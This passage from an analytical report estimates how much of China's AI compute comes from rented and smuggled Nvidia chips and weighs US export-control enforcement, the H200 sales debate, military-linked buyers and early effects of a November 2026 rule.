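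The Institute for Progress (IFP) gave a different breakdown in October, estimating that rented chips supply about 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. Chinese factories had produced more chips by then, which would reduce the rented share. The two estimates are also compatible within their uncertainty. If rented compute were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range and everything else stayed the same, the rented share would be 25 per cent.

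Chinese companies seem able to use much of the rented compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. In a training run the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the Economist reports that Chinese companies have developed sophisticated operations for training models overseas.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

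Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch puts this at about a third of China's compute, whereas IFP's figure is about a fifth, mainly because Epoch leaves rented chips out of the total. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents to the total lowers Epoch's share to just over a fifth.

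Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways. The first started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the second adjustment. If the known cases are 80 per cent of the trade, the total is 1.25 times the known amount, but if they are 10 per cent, it is ten times that amount. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

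Epoch's other approach started from sellers in China, where trading these chips is legal. Following earlier work by CNAS, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. For 2024 its ranges centre on about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which makes 120,000 chips. Epoch thought about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of 146,000, not far from its full model's median of 169,000. For both years together, this approach gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

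Epoch then averaged the two, giving more weight to the known cases. Averaging narrows the range, perhaps too much, since some of the same cases inform both approaches. The evidence is also thin, because two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean data-centre company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the known total. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. One more large case, or an acquittal, could change these figures considerably. Smuggling is still unlikely to be negligible, because reporters found dozens of sellers in China and saw photographs of restricted chips and contracts for them.

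### Prosecution and blacklisting

In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment says that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The case is continuing, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the other allegations in Epoch's list.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Justice Department was still investigating in November 2026. If any of Megaspeed's chips reached China in 2024, they could have been training models for two years by then.

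Blacklisting is faster than prosecution because it doesn't require a conviction. A data centre operator that ignores the November rule risks being put on the Entity List, which would make it hard to buy more American chips. That should worry a large operator that wants to keep expanding, but it may worry a small one with only Chinese customers much less. People in the industry expect some of these small operators to sell their chips to smugglers. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions.

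The US government is also posting more export-control officers abroad. It had eight in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand. The president has asked Congress for enough money to have 65 by the end of 2027. The officers inspect data centres and warehouses, and one inspection helped build the case over the $510 million of servers.

Location tracking may help them decide where to look. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed a way to track its chips' location. Tang and Tran report that early versions of such systems were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, and that Nvidia's appeared to cover only its newer Blackwell chips. That level of accuracy is enough to flag a chip that should be in Malaysia and seems to be in northern China, but it is less useful near a border. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman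 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced progress on a bill against chip smuggling.

### Whether to sell or deny

Trump argued that selling the H200 would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei will lose the revenue and demanding customers it needs to improve its own products.

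Opponents reply that China will buy American chips for as long as they are useful and build its own anyway. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued in a letter that total computing power matters more than each chip's quality, so selling H200s would give away an American advantage. He added that Huawei's apparent progress had come from chips obtained illegally from foreign factories, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Tang and Tran likewise expected Chinese companies to use the H200 only until domestic production could take over.

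The events of 2026 were a poor test of what H200 sales would do, because so few chips reached China. But they did expose a weakness in the case for selling. The United States cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in, and Beijing can admit enough to relieve a shortage and then stop.

Beijing's caution also suggests that Trump was partly right about demand. Beijing would have little reason to keep H200s out if they posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers. Exporters asked to ship 3.4 million chips, more than twice the number of AI chips Huawei expected to make in 2026, which suggests that Chinese companies badly wanted them. These companies might well have become more dependent on Nvidia if allowed to choose.

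The H20 is a better test of whether China buys both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s to Chinese customers before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Huawei's share of the Chinese AI chip market still roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth, according to a Chinese broker the Economist cites. H20 sales did not stop Huawei from growing, though they may have slowed it. The H20 was also poor at training, so Huawei faced less competition in training chips than it would from the H200.

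The case for denial also has a weakness, because Chinese companies that cannot buy a chip may rent or smuggle one. If IFP is right, renting and smuggling supply nearly half of China's AI compute. Some licensed H200s would therefore have replaced chips that Chinese companies were already renting or smuggling, and Washington would at least have known the buyer and collected its 25 per cent. This argument for selling weakens if the November rule works, because licensed chips would then be more likely to add to China's total.

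On balance, the opponents have the stronger argument about dependence. Selling the chips would have given China a large, immediate gain in computing power. In return, the sales were supposed to make Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but Beijing was already working to prevent that.

### Military buyers

Democrats Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks objected to H200 sales on military grounds. In a letter quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, they cited the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications".

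Four of the companies that received approvals, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Together they account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing". But the listing describes a company's connections and is not evidence that the armed forces would have used these chips. Tencent and Alibaba also have enormous civilian businesses that need chips. American officials would find it very hard to check how the chips were used once they were in China.

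C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* looks for more direct evidence in Chinese purchasing records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. It argues that their academic status helped to hide ties to military and intelligence organisations.

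The examples it gives are mostly indirect. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a state-owned naval shipbuilder's design institute, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. Peking University's order was for a medical AI system and included restricted networking equipment.

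These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach institutions with some defence connections, but they do not establish that anyone used the chips for military work. The quantities are also tiny. Even if all 56 chips were H100s, training DeepSeek's V3 on them would take nearly six years. A military laboratory could still use a few dozen chips to run an existing model or train a system to recognise ships in satellite images. The armed forces presumably don't advertise their most sensitive purchases, so the public records probably understate military use, but nobody can say by how much.

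### Early signs of the November rule's effect

By early December some companies had changed their plans. Damac, a Dubai-based data-centre company, reportedly provides infrastructure for Alibaba. The day after the rule took effect, its Malaysian arm gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal it had announced days before. Aolani, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. If other operators do the same, some of the compute China loses will go to its American competitors.

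Tencent's president has said training of its Hunyuan models will slow and updates will come later. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on its own chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late. Lin cites a Reuters source who thought the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

It is too early to blame the rule for much of this delay. Data centres already serving Chinese customers can apparently keep doing so until 17 February, and a model due in November would have needed most of its training before the rule existed. The American crackdown on distillation, or ordinary technical problems, may explain more of the delay.

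The formula from the earlier discussion of compute and lag gives a rough estimate of how far losing rented compute would set China back. IFP estimates that China rents 24 per cent of its compute. Losing all of that would increase the American advantage by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.76, or 1.32. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the lag would lengthen by ln 1.32 ÷ ln 13 years, or little more than a month. The companies that depend most on renting could suffer far more than this average. One that had rented three-quarters of its compute abroad would fall behind by another six and a half months.

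Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than some rivals do. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations predicts that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it loses all overseas compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips to fall back on. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek have no other profitable business to support them, and they need to keep releasing models to attract investors.

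Analysts also expect the pressure to ease eventually. Kyle Chan forecasts that the gap with American models will widen in the near term, but that a move to Chinese chips could leave the industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, though this is a forecast of market share, not output. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.
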